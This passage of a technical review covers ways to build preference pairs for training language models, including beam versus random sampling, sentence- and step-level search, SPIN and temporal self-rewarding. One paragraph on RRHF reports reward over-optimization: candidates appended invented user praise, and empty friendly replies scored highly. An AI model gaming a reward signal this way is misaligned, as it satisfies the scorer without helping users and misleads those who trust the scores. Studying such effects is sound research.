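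The right-hand column may explain the difference. Across decoding methods, the trained policy's reward came close to the average reward of the best response it was trained on for each prompt. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns to produce in one attempt what would otherwise require generating several responses and keeping the best. If so, a decoding method should be judged by its best candidate for each prompt, and random sampling's best candidates may have been better. This remains a guess because the paper gives no candidate scores for random sampling. The human evaluation doesn't compare the two decoding methods either, since it covers only RRHF models trained with diverse beam search, which won 27 comparisons against PPO, lost 25 and tied 48.

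Repeating the procedure helped more than changing the type of beam search. In each further round, the newly trained model generated new candidates with diverse beam search. The final reward rose from −1.02 after the first round to −0.96 after the second and −0.94 after the third. One round of random sampling matched two rounds of diverse beam search.

The best candidates improved much faster over these rounds, from −0.95 to −0.77 and then −0.65, while the spread of scores within the candidate sets shrank. Part of that improvement was spurious, because some candidates continued with an invented exchange in which a user praised the answer, and the reward model scored this highly. The researchers cut off such text when testing the models but left it in the training responses. Generating candidates from the current policy throughout training led to more extreme over-optimization, with friendly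 but empty replies earning a reward of +0.34.

### Two later comparisons that disagree

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, compared diverse beam search and random sampling with equal numbers of candidates. Their system had two small language models in a row. The first wrote a draft $y$, and the second used the prompt $x$ and the draft to write the final answer $z$. The researchers wanted to train both models with DPO, but their dataset contained preferences only between final answers. DPO needs the probability of each final answer, which is a sum over every draft that could have led to it:

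$$P(z \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid x, y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, so they approximated it with a few drafts, generated anew after each training step. Diverse beam search suits this task well because the drafts should be distinct and cover as much of the total probability as possible. A duplicate draft adds no information, and an improbable one adds almost nothing to the sum.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained system's answers with those of the same two models before training. With two drafts, the system won 68.5 percent of comparisons when trained with diverse beam search and 66.8 percent when trained with random sampling. With four drafts, it won 68.2 and 66.7 percent. Five random drafts did no better, at 66.0 percent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also noticed that random sampling often produced near-duplicates.

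Beam search's advantage is consistent but too small to rely on. The evaluation used 193 prompts, so a lead of 1.7 percentage points amounts to about three prompts, and the standard error of each win rate is around 3.4 points. The paper's main experiment also used two drafts from diverse beam search and gave a win rate of 66.4 percent, so the method's win rate varied between experiments by more than its lead over random sampling.

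*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* examined the candidates directly, without any preference training. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct wrote ten continuations for each of 50 passages of web text. To measure diversity, the researchers turned each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and took the logarithm of a determinant computed from the similarities between embeddings. Values closer to zero mean more diversity. For two continuations with cosine similarity $c$, the measure equals $\log(1 - c^2)$, which is −0.29 when $c = 0.5$ and −2.33 when $c = 0.95$.

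| Method | Average log-probability | Diversity of meaning | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search | −15.0 | −15.1 | 0.58 |
| Random sampling, temperature 0.6 | −39.6 | −8.4 | 0.83 |
| Determinantal beam search | −161.8 | −5.2 | 0.87 |

Of the three methods, diverse beam search clearly produced the least diverse continuations. Determinantal beam search compares whole partial texts for overlapping word sequences and selects a dissimilar set at each step. Its continuations were the most diverse, but the model assigned them extremely low probabilities.

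The paper concludes that neither beam method matches sampling in the trade-off between quality and diversity. The table doesn't quite establish this for diverse beam search, because a typical continuation from that method was about 50 billion times as probable as one from random sampling. Sampling at a lower temperature would have given more probable and less diverse text, but the experiment didn't go below 0.6. The paper also measures quality by log-probability, which RRHF's test on human preferences gives good reason to doubt.

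### Why the results differ

The comparisons of diverse beam search with random sampling differ in almost every respect.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the candidates | Ranked for training | Drafts inside a two-model system | No training |
| Candidates per prompt | 4 | 2 or 4 | 10 |
| Diversity penalty | 1 | 20 | 1 |
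| Sampling temperature | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Measure | Reward-model score | Win rate of the trained system | Similarity of the candidates |
| Method ahead | Random sampling | Diverse beam search, narrowly | Random sampling |

The penalty is probably the most important difference in settings. With a penalty of 1, the second group repeats the first group's token whenever that token is more than 2.7 times as probable as the next best. This is common in fluent text, because grammar often leaves only one natural continuation. A penalty of 20 divides the token's probability by about 485 million, so the groups almost never choose the same token at the same position. Temperature can't explain the disagreement, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues sampled at the highest temperature, which should have made random sampling more diverse, and still found near-duplicates.

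The purposes also differ. The sum over drafts needs drafts that cover a lot of probability, while a preference pair needs two responses that a judge can tell apart, preferably including a good one. The system-level experiment doesn't test whether beam search produces such pairs.

Embeddings can also be a poor measure of useful variety. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* took solutions to school mathematics problems and changed either the final answer or only the wording and layout. With the paper's embedding model for mathematics, changing the answer moved the embedding further than changing the wording and layout in only 5 percent of comparisons. Its embedding model for web text did even worse. A set of solutions can therefore look diverse because the wording varies, even if every solution reaches the same answer.

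Random sampling has this problem too. Among pairs of sampled solutions to the same problem, only 12 percent had different final answers. An LLM judge classified another 9 percent as different routes to the same answer and the remaining 79 percent as the same solution reworded. The judge may have been too strict about what counts as a different route, since it classified 87 of 100 pairs with different stated arithmetic as the same solution. A program compared the final answers, so the 12 percent figure doesn't depend on the judge. If the only available label is whether the answer is correct, at most 12 percent of these pairs could contain one right answer and one wrong one.

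Stochastic beam search did better here. It adds random noise to the scores of partial responses so that the result is a random draw of distinct responses. On 50 mathematics problems, sets of ten solutions from this method contained 2.91 different answers on average, compared with 1.54 for random sampling. Individual solutions were about equally likely to be correct (67 and 68 percent). At least one of the ten was correct for 93.8 percent of problems, compared with 92.5 percent for random sampling. Each problem has only one correct answer, so the additional answers are wrong and could serve as rejected responses.

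The advantage didn't carry over to the web text, where stochastic beam search and random sampling at the same temperature produced continuations with nearly equal log-probability and diversity. Stochastic beam search guarantees only that no two responses are identical, and long continuations are rarely identical even without it.

Lys and colleagues found a clearer advantage for search in text diffusion models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several passes. At each pass, their search methods kept a few promising versions of the whole text. With the same number of model calls, all of these methods produced more probable and more varied text than independent sampling. Pushing harder for diversity increased variety without lowering quality up to a point, after which quality fell sharply. Their version of diverse beam search reached that point earlier than their own method,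 which scores the selected set as a whole. These models don't build text from left to right, so they have no direct equivalent of the early commitment to "Yes" in the example, and the result may not apply to ordinary language models.

### Where distinct outputs help

Beam search's guarantee of distinct outputs is most valuable when few outputs are valid. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a list of products that a customer had chosen and write the title of the next one. They blocked any token that would lead to a title outside the catalogue. The remaining tokens had very uneven probabilities, so repeated sampling kept producing the same titles.

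A small calculation shows how wasteful this can be. Suppose one title has a probability of 0.7 and thirty others have 0.01 each. Sixteen random draws then contain on average

$$1 + 30\,(1 - 0.99^{16}) \approx 5.5$$

different titles, and the rest are repeats. A beam search of width 16 returns 16 different titles. In conversation the guarantee is worth far less, because two independently sampled answers of a hundred words are almost never identical. The usual trouble there is two answers that say the same thing in different words, and beam search does nothing to prevent it.

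Tan, Chen and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning that compares titles within a group generated by the model. The title the customer chose next earned a reward of 1, and every other title earned 0. When a group contains repeated titles, the model has fewer different wrong titles to learn from. The researchers compared beam search with ordinary sampling and with "dynamic" sampling, which generates extra titles and then picks a varied subset that includes the correct one if possible. They measured how often the correct title appeared among the model's top recommendations on a dataset of industrial and scientific products from Amazon.

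| Method | Correct title in the top 5 | Correct title in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| Dynamic sampling | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary sampling | 12.2% | 14.5% |

Beam search did 18 percent better than ordinary sampling, in relative terms, for the top ten. During training, the variety of titles fell sharply with both forms of sampling but stayed high with beam search. The test may slightly favour beam search because it requires a ranked list of different titles, much like the lists beam search produces in training.

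Probability also helped in choosing what to discourage. In a further experiment, the researchers penalized wrong titles more the higher they ranked by probability, because they considered these the mistakes the model was most likely to make. The correct title appeared in the top ten no more often than before, but it tended to be nearer the top. NDCG for the top ten, which gives more credit for a higher place in the list, rose from 0.1220 to 0.1256. For preference pairs in general, this suggests that beam search may be better at finding rejected responses than chosen ones. A highly probable bad answer is worth training against because the model would otherwise write it often.

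This evidence comes from a task with an unambiguous correct answer, and from reinforcement learning, not DPO.

### Computing cost

Beam search and random sampling need similar amounts of computation for small sets of candidates, so efficiency gives little reason to prefer either. A beam search of width 4 runs the model on four partial responses at each step, as does drawing four samples in parallel. Beam search does some extra work because it compares the partial responses after every token, and the groups in diverse beam search have to wait for one another. Samples are independent, so a developer can spread them over many machines. Wang, Xu and colleagues call top-k sampling, which draws from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, significantly more efficient than beam search, though they give no measurements.

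In the RRHF experiments, generating the candidates took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs. Yuan and colleagues give this single range for beam search, diverse beam search and random sampling. Their training figures imply about 307,000 candidates for roughly 77,000 prompts, generated in 32 to 48 GPU-hours. Training on the finished set took another four to six hours. Generating candidates from the current policy during training took about 30 hours in all, so when the candidates were generated affected the total time far more than the decoding method did.

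For the recommendation model, Tan, Chen and colleagues got better results with beam search than with dynamic sampling. Beam search also needed fewer generations, because dynamic sampling has to generate more titles than it keeps.

However, oversampling can be worthwhile for open-ended text if judging a response takes much more effort than generating it. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* describes drawing 400 continuations in about 20 seconds on one A100, then choosing ten that were both probable and dissimilar. Computing the embeddings took another 0.2 seconds, and the fastest selection method took 13 milliseconds. The chosen ten were more probable and more diverse than ten ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.6, but they required generating forty times as many continuations. On a set of harder mathematics problems, selecting ten solutions from 100 in a similar way raised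 the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 73.5 to 77.7 percent. On the easier school problems, it did not raise that share, and it lowered the share of solutions that were correct.

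## Can feedback steer the search while a response is being written?

In most of the experiments so far, a person or a machine ranked the candidates after the model had finished writing them, but feedback can also come earlier. The model writes several versions of the next sentence or reasoning step, a rater scores them, and the search continues from selected ones. *MITS* (2025) answers reasoning questions with this kind of search, a beam search that adds a whole step at a time and uses a separate score instead of the text's probability.

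Suppose a response has five sentences and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. A finished response is entirely right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.17, and at least one of four finished responses is entirely right 52 percent of the time. If the model instead writes four versions of each sentence and a perfect rater picks a right one whenever there is one, the response is entirely right with probability (1 − 0.3⁴)⁵ = 0.96. Both methods generate 20 sentences. But if the rater picks a right sentence only 80 percent of the time, the response is entirely right only 33 percent of the time, because every mistake stays in it.

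### Calibrated Self-Rewarding

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, used sentence-level search to make preference pairs for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Such models often hallucinate, which here means they mention objects that are not in the picture. The researchers used about 13,000 images with prompts asking for detailed descriptions or complex reasoning.

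LLaVA first generates several candidate sentences with diverse beam search, and each candidate ends at a full stop. Every sentence $s$ then receives a score:

$$R(s) = 0.9\,R_I(s) + 0.1\,R_T(s)$$

The image relevance $R_I$ is computed with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable embeddings. $R_I$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence, multiplied by 100, with negative values set to zero. $R_T$ is the probability that LLaVA assigns to the sentence. The search keeps the sentences with the highest and lowest scores, generates new sentences after each, and repeats until the responses end. A response's total score is the sum of its sentence scores. The response with the highest total becomes the chosen one, and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one. After DPO training on these pairs, the new model repeats the process on the same prompts, for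 three rounds in all.

If the formula is applied as written, LLaVA's own probability has almost no effect on the total score. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has an $R_T$ of about 0.01, while a cosine similarity of 0.25 gives an $R_I$ of 25. The average totals in the paper are around 0.5, so the researchers probably rescaled the scores.

### Why the search keeps the worst sentences

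The search keeps both high- and low-scoring sentences, whereas ordinary beam search would discard the low-scoring ones. Each sentence's score combines its relevance to the image with its probability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a picture of a blue bus on a street, "A blue bus drives down a street" has a relevance of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, so it scores 0.75. "A bus stands in a city" scores 0.59, and "A truck is parked beside a bus" scores 0.31. The search keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring of these three, then adds two possible second sentences to each.

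| First sentence | Score | Score of second sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blue bus drives down a street. | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| A blue bus drives down a street. | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| A truck is parked beside a bus. | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| A truck is parked beside a bus. | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The pair consists of the first and last rows, with a gap of 0.94. A search that kept only the best opening would have to pair the first two rows, whose gap is only 0.30. Neither response would mention the imaginary truck, so DPO would have no example of that mistake to discourage.

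Bad openings also tend to lead to further errors. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that hallucinated objects become more frequent towards the end of a caption. Removing them from the second sentence made them rarer in the sentences that followed. A search that continues from a bad sentence will therefore often produce a response with several errors, which can serve as a clear rejected example.

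LLaVA still generates the rejected response itself. Zhou and colleagues compared such responses with good answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors, and LLaVA assigned lower probabilities to the GPT-4 versions. They argue that the model would learn little from these versions because it can too easily tell them apart from good answers, but they tested only the probabilities and did not train on the edited responses. Their experiments also don't include a search without the worst branches, so they don't show how much these branches contribute to the result.

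### Results, and how much the search contributed

Zhou and colleagues report an average relative gain of 7.62 percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA across 12 scores from ten benchmarks. With every score on a 100-point scale, their published results average 66.6 before training and 72.1 afterwards, a rise of slightly over 8 percent.

Hallucination fell much more sharply. On 500 images, the share of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the image fell from 48.8 to 21.0 percent. It had already reached 26.6 percent after the first round. The paper calls this measure sentence-level, although it applies to a whole caption. Shorter captions explain little of the drop, since average length fell only from 89 to 83.

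The closest comparison is with a self-rewarding method that has no separate image score. LLaVA sampled two finished responses to each prompt and picked the better one itself. With this method, its hallucination rate was 24.0 percent, only three points higher than with Calibrated Self-Rewarding. The gap amounts to 15 captions out of 500, and each rate has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The difference was clearer for the 13-billion-parameter model, which had a rate of 28.0 percent with Calibrated Self-Rewarding and 37.0 percent with the simpler method.

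Neither comparison isolates the effect of beam search, because Calibrated Self-Rewarding changed both the feedback and how LLaVA generated its candidates. Another experiment kept the search and changed only the score. The self-rewarding row below averages the published benchmark results in the same way.

| How the pairs were made | Average, 7B | Average, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.6 | 68.1 |
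| Two finished samples, judged by LLaVA | 70.3 | 69.4 |
| Sentence search, LLaVA's probability only | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Sentence search, image relevance only | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence search, both scores | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Sentence-level search did worse than choosing between two finished samples when LLaVA's own probability was the only score, so search was no improvement without good feedback. The weight given to image relevance in the score also had a large effect on hallucination. The share of the 7B model's captions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 40.8 percent at a weight of 0.1 to 28.2 percent at 0.5 and 21.0 percent at 0.9.

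Image relevance alone did surprisingly badly, since it makes up nine tenths of the combined score. CLIP may give high scores to clumsy sentences that happen to name the right objects, and LLaVA's probability may filter these out. Sampling finished responses at random and ranking them with the same combined score would settle the value of the search, but this experiment is missing.

*Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024) compared feedback-guided and independent sampling for text, using the same reward model and number of responses for each. The guided method scores only finished responses, but it does so halfway through sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses, then 16 revisions of the highest-scoring one. The best of these 32 had a length-corrected win rate of 36.7 percent, compared with 32.9 percent for the best of 32 independent samples.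 Early feedback can therefore improve the best candidate, although this test measured the selected answers and not a model trained on them.

### Pairs that share a beginning

Calibrated Self-Rewarding scores every sentence but pairs whole responses, so the pairs used for DPO don't show which sentence was bad. If a rejected solution has four correct steps and one mistake, training lowers the probability of all five relative to the chosen solution. A step-level pair avoids this by comparing two continuations of the same partial response. For 17 × 24, the partial response might split the problem into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4. The chosen continuation is then "340 + 68" and the rejected one is "340 + 64".

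The DPO loss itself shows why this works. Let $h$ be the shared beginning, and $a$ and $b$ the chosen and rejected continuations. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the log-ratio splits into a part for the beginning and a part for the continuation:

$$\rho(h,a) - \rho(h,b) = [\rho(h) + \rho(a \mid h)] - [\rho(h) + \rho(b \mid h)] = \rho(a \mid h) - \rho(b \mid h)$$

The responses' shared beginning cancels out, so the label affects only the text that differs. If both responses end right after the step where they differ, the label applies only to that step.

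Developers use such pairs for several purposes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes pairs for an agent that fills in web forms. Two attempts reach the same page, where one sets a priority field to "High", as the task requires, and the other sets it to "Low". In *Think Less, Locally* (2026), both continuations in a pair start from the same point in a chain of reasoning. The chosen one is the shortest that passes verification, and the rejected one is the model's original, longer text, so the model learns when to stop.

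Peng and colleagues built step-level pairs for LLaVA-1.5 with random sampling instead of beam search. Two object detectors checked the image for the objects mentioned in each candidate sentence. If both failed to find an object, the sentence counted as hallucinated, and if they disagreed, the researchers ignored the object. A clean sentence and a hallucinated one formed a pair, and the process continued from the clean one. With 8,600 pairs, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 52.7 to 4.3 percent. This result isn't comparable with the 21.0 percent above because it comes from a different benchmark, but it shows that sentence-level feedback can work well without beam search.

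Peng and colleagues also tried continuing from the model's default sentence, which gave a hallucination rate of 8.6 percent, and from a hallucinated sentence, which gave 14.3 percent. This does not necessarily conflict with keeping the worst branches, as Calibrated Self-Rewarding does, because the two methods use those branches differently. In a step-level pair, a bad beginning appears in both responses and cancels out, so training teaches the model what to write after a mistake without discouraging the mistake. In Calibrated Self-Rewarding, the bad beginning normally appears only in the rejected response, so training makes it less probable.

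### A search over reasoning steps

A search that branches at every step can yield a preference pair at every branching point. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) used Monte Carlo tree search to build trees for 60 logic problems. This method explores promising branches more often and updates their scores using results from further down the tree. The highest- and lowest-scoring decisions became the chosen and rejected responses.

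Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested a simpler search on mathematics. They used SFT to teach two Qwen2.5-Math models to solve problems in numbered steps and to judge individual steps. Monte Carlo tree search helped produce the training examples for judging, but not the preference pairs.

To make the preference pairs, the model wrote six candidates for the next step and compared them. Each candidate's score was the number of comparisons it won. The best and worst candidates formed a pair, and the solution continued from the best. If all six scored the same, the search went back a step. The three rounds of DPO used 400, 800 and 1,200 questions. The models' solutions initially averaged about 6 to 12 steps, depending on the benchmark, so 400 questions would give roughly 2,400 to 4,700 pairs. Many of these pairs overlap, like those from the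 InstructGPT rankings.

The researchers compared this with self-rewarding on whole responses. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and type of pair | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 7B, whole responses | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
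| 72B, whole responses | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |

Step-level pairs improved both models more, but two small tests strongly affect these averages. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, yet each counts for a sixth of the average. For the 72B model, eight more correct answers on these tests account for 3.75 of the 4.7 points gained with step-level pairs. Six fewer correct answers account for the whole drop in the last row. On the larger MATH benchmark, step-level pairs raised the 72B model's accuracy from 75.6 to 76.6 percent and the 7B model's from 69.5 to 73.3 percent.

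The step-level method compares two steps, while the whole-response method scores each solution, so the kind of judgement changed along with the length of the text. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with people was 0.88 for comparing steps and 0.32 for scoring solutions. Better labels could therefore explain much of the step-level method's advantage, even if shared beginnings added little.

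Training also led the 72B model to solve MATH problems in fewer, longer steps. The average number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5 and the average step length rose from 61 to 97 units, while the total length hardly changed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues partly attribute this to the judge's preferences. A judge that evaluates one step at a time may favour the candidate that gets further with the problem, which rewards putting more into each step.

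### When a partial score misleads

A rater of partial responses has to judge text without knowing what it will lead to. A sentence can match an image perfectly and still lead the model to invent details in the next one. *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (2024) tested this with 500 images. LLaVA-Next-7B wrote six candidate sentences for each image. CLIP and a value model, which predicts how good the rest of the response will be, each selected one of the six. LLaVA then completed both captions in the same way. The captions that began with the value model's choices contained fewer hallucinations.

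This is a direct reason to be cautious about Calibrated Self-Rewarding, which relies on CLIP's immediate scores. According to *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025), the value model also bases its estimates on CLIP similarity, so its advantage would come from looking ahead rather than from a better measure of relevance.

For problems with a known answer, a developer can look ahead from each step by finishing the solution several times and counting how often the result is correct. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes labels of this kind from Math-Shepherd, an automatic method for scoring reasoning steps. These labels take a lot of compute, since eight completions for each of six candidates come to 48 per step, or 288 for a six-step solution. They are also noisy. If the model succeeds from a step half the time, a success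 rate estimated from eight completions has a standard error of 18 percentage points. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the step was right, since the model may have corrected a mistake later.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, avoid scoring partial solutions because they think steering a search step by step can introduce biases that spread errors. Their model finishes 16 solutions to each problem before the method selects any. The method then merges equivalent steps into a tree and pairs a short correct solution with a longer or incorrect one. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.8 to 58.3 percent, while the average length of its correct solutions fell from 7,346 tokens to 5,688. Labels based on the known final answer are more reliable, but they apply to whole solutions and don't identify the step that went wrong.

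## Can earlier and later versions of a model supply the two sides of a pair?

Training a model in rounds produces a series of checkpoints that can all answer the same prompts. A developer can pool these answers and have a rater pick the better one, regardless of which version wrote it. To save the expense of rating, the developer can instead mark the newer version's answer as chosen without reading it, assuming that training has improved the model.

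Assuming that the newer version's response is better can be barely more accurate than chance. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, annotators compared new versions with their immediate predecessors and preferred the new one only 50.2 to 52.5 percent of the time, so labels based on age would have contradicted them in nearly half of all cases. By the earlier estimate for Anthropic's HH data, a single human label is wrong about a quarter of the time.

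Versions further apart give more reliable labels. Version 3 won 37.4 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o, and version 7 won 46.2 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates imply a reward difference of 0.36, so version 7 would beat version 3 about 59 percent of the time. Labeling the newer version's response as the better one would still be wrong in about two cases out of five.

### Pooling versions for a rater

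Meta drew response pairs from a pool of models throughout the training of Llama 3, which it released in 2024. For each text prompt, annotators compared responses from two models trained on different data and with different methods, so one might be better at code and another at ordinary conversation. For questions about images, the responses came from a pool of the best recent models, which Meta updated every week. Annotators rated the difference on a seven-point scale and could correct mistakes in the chosen response.

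Meta trained its text reward model on every comparison available but used only the latest batches for DPO. For the image model, Meta dropped comparisons from DPO that had become too off-policy, for example because the underlying pretrained model had changed.

Meta also built preference pairs from responses discarded during rejection sampling, in which a model writes many responses to a prompt and the developers keep only the best for SFT. If they keep one of ten, the other nine can serve as rejected responses. These require no extra generation and come from a recent version of the model, so they are close to on-policy. But they aren't necessarily bad. For image questions with a known answer, Meta first checked which responses were correct and then used a reward model to choose among the correct ones. A discarded response could therefore be correct but less well written, and a pair containing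 it would train the model on style rather than accuracy.

Later projects have kept the pool and changed how they filter and rate the responses. Nie and colleagues took alternative responses from a pool of models or had a model rewrite existing ones, and annotators ranked them by how engaging they were. The researchers then filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that their reward model wouldn't learn to prefer answers just for being longer or having more emojis. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes removing near-duplicates before people rate the responses. The annotators first see a suggested ranking from the latest reward model, which saves time but could sway them.

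A pool of responses can also yield preference pairs without human raters. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025), three models each wrote 15 responses to a prompt, and the panel scored them. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.75. Even without annotators, collecting the data took about 80 hours, compared with 10 hours to train each model.

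### SPIN and its disappearing signal

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no rater. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts with an SFT dataset, in which each prompt already has a good answer. The model writes its own answer to every prompt, which becomes the rejected response, and the dataset's answer becomes the chosen one. Training on these pairs produces a new version of the model, which writes the rejected answers for the next round.

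One prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer names buses as the usual choice, with a caveat about having no current data. The model's first answer gives invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer has no percentages and includes a caveat about lacking the latest figures.

SPIN's loss is the DPO loss with the previous version as the reference model and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. SPIN gets its labels differently, by assuming that the dataset's answer is better than the model's. This assumption becomes less true as the model improves.

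Suppose people reply warmly to the user with the presentation 80 percent of the time and briskly 20 percent of the time, while the model does each half the time. The chosen answer is warm and the rejected one brisk in 40 percent of pairs. The reverse is true in 10 percent, and both answers have the same tone in the rest, so training favours warmth on balance. Once the model also writes warm answers 80 percent of the time, each kind of mixed pair makes up 16 percent of the data, and their effects cancel. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove the general result that a model whose answers match the dataset's distribution already minimises the loss, so the dataset limits what the model can learn.

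If each round reached the exact minimum of its loss, the next version would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. With $\lambda = 2$, the share of warm answers would go from 50 percent to 66.7, 73.9 and 77.1 percent, with a smaller gain each time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it would jump to 94.1 percent and then fall back to 50. Any smaller value would overshoot by more in every round. Real training stops well short of the minimum, so small values can still work, but Chen, Deng and colleagues note that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable as the model approaches the data.

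SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The model had already been through SFT, and SPIN used 50,000 prompts from the same SFT dataset. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32 and the last two together 1.04. Further SFT on the full dataset added less than a point. One round of SPIN matched DPO training on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, and two rounds beat it.

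The chosen answers came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues that OpenAI's models wrote, although the paper describes the answers as human. The experiment therefore shows a 7-billion-parameter model learning to imitate more capable models, and it doesn't test whether human answers work as well.

SPIN did much worse as a baseline in the later *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a different set of prompts and answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate fell from 6.0 percent to 5.3 after the first round and 4.7 after the second and third, then rose to 6.8 after the fourth. Average answer length went up and down, from 1,712 characters after the first round to 1,150, 1,705 and 1,404 after the next three. Overshooting would produce this kind of pattern, and the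 researchers used a coefficient of 0.1, but four rounds are too few to establish the cause.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) also criticises SPIN for instability between rounds and for a mismatch between training and generation. Like DPO, SPIN trains on log-ratios, but the model generates text using the probabilities themselves.

Taking rejected answers from more than one version can make the rounds less erratic. SPIN's official code draws them equally from the previous two versions, as *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) points out. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) extends this to the three most recent.

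### When one version writes both sides

Self-rewarding training (2024) removes the fixed answers as well. The model writes several responses to each prompt and is then prompted to score each one out of five. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces the next version of the model, which writes and scores the next set of responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues followed the same sequence with their step-level pairs.

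Since the chosen responses can improve from round to round, this method has no fixed ceiling like SPIN's. But the rejected responses improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score both responses in each pair. The quality gap shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more alike.

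They explain the effect on training with the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each pair changes the model's parameters. If $m$ is the margin, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket is the change that would make the chosen response more probable, minus the change that would do the same for the rejected one. If the responses are near-paraphrases, the two changes are almost the same, so they nearly cancel. The factor in front of the bracket never exceeds $\beta$, so it can't compensate.

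The formal proof treats a text as a point that can move smoothly, which is at best an approximation. The argument also concerns the similarity of two answers, not their quality. Two equally good answers can be completely different, and such a pair still has a large gradient. But its label is close to arbitrary, so the changes tend to cancel out over many pairs, and the model learns little from them, as it does from pairs of similar answers.

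### Taking the two sides from the past and the future

Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the two sides apart by drawing them from different versions. The initial model $M_0$ comes from SFT on 5,000 ordinary answers and 1,871 examples of judging. In each round, the current model $M_i$ and the other versions answer 5,000 new prompts, and $M_i$ does all the scoring:

1. $M_i$ and $M_0$ each write seven responses to every prompt.
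2. The best response from $M_i$ becomes the chosen one. The worst response from $M_0$ becomes the rejected one if it scores below everything from $M_i$. Otherwise, the worst response from $M_i$ takes that place.
3. DPO on these pairs turns $M_i$ into a temporary "future" model, $M_f$.
4. $M_f$ writes seven responses to the same prompts. If its best response scores higher than the chosen one, it replaces it. The rejected response stays the same.
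5. DPO on the new pairs, starting again from $M_i$, produces $M_{i+1}$.

At both training steps, the researchers discard any pair whose chosen response doesn't score higher than the rejected one.

Suppose the current model's seven answers about the presentation score between 3 and 4 points. Ordinary self-rewarding would form a pair with a gap of one point. If the worst answer from $M_0$ scores 1, the gap grows to three points, and if the future model writes an answer worth 5, it grows to four. Older answers are only candidates for the rejected side, and the future model's answers are only candidates for the chosen side. The method does not require older answers to be worse, because the judge can always use the current model's own responses instead.

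After two rounds of temporal self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 29.44 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69 percent after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Each temporal round trains two models, so both methods used four DPO runs. But two temporal rounds require generating 210,000 responses, while four ordinary rounds would require 140,000 if they also used seven responses per prompt.

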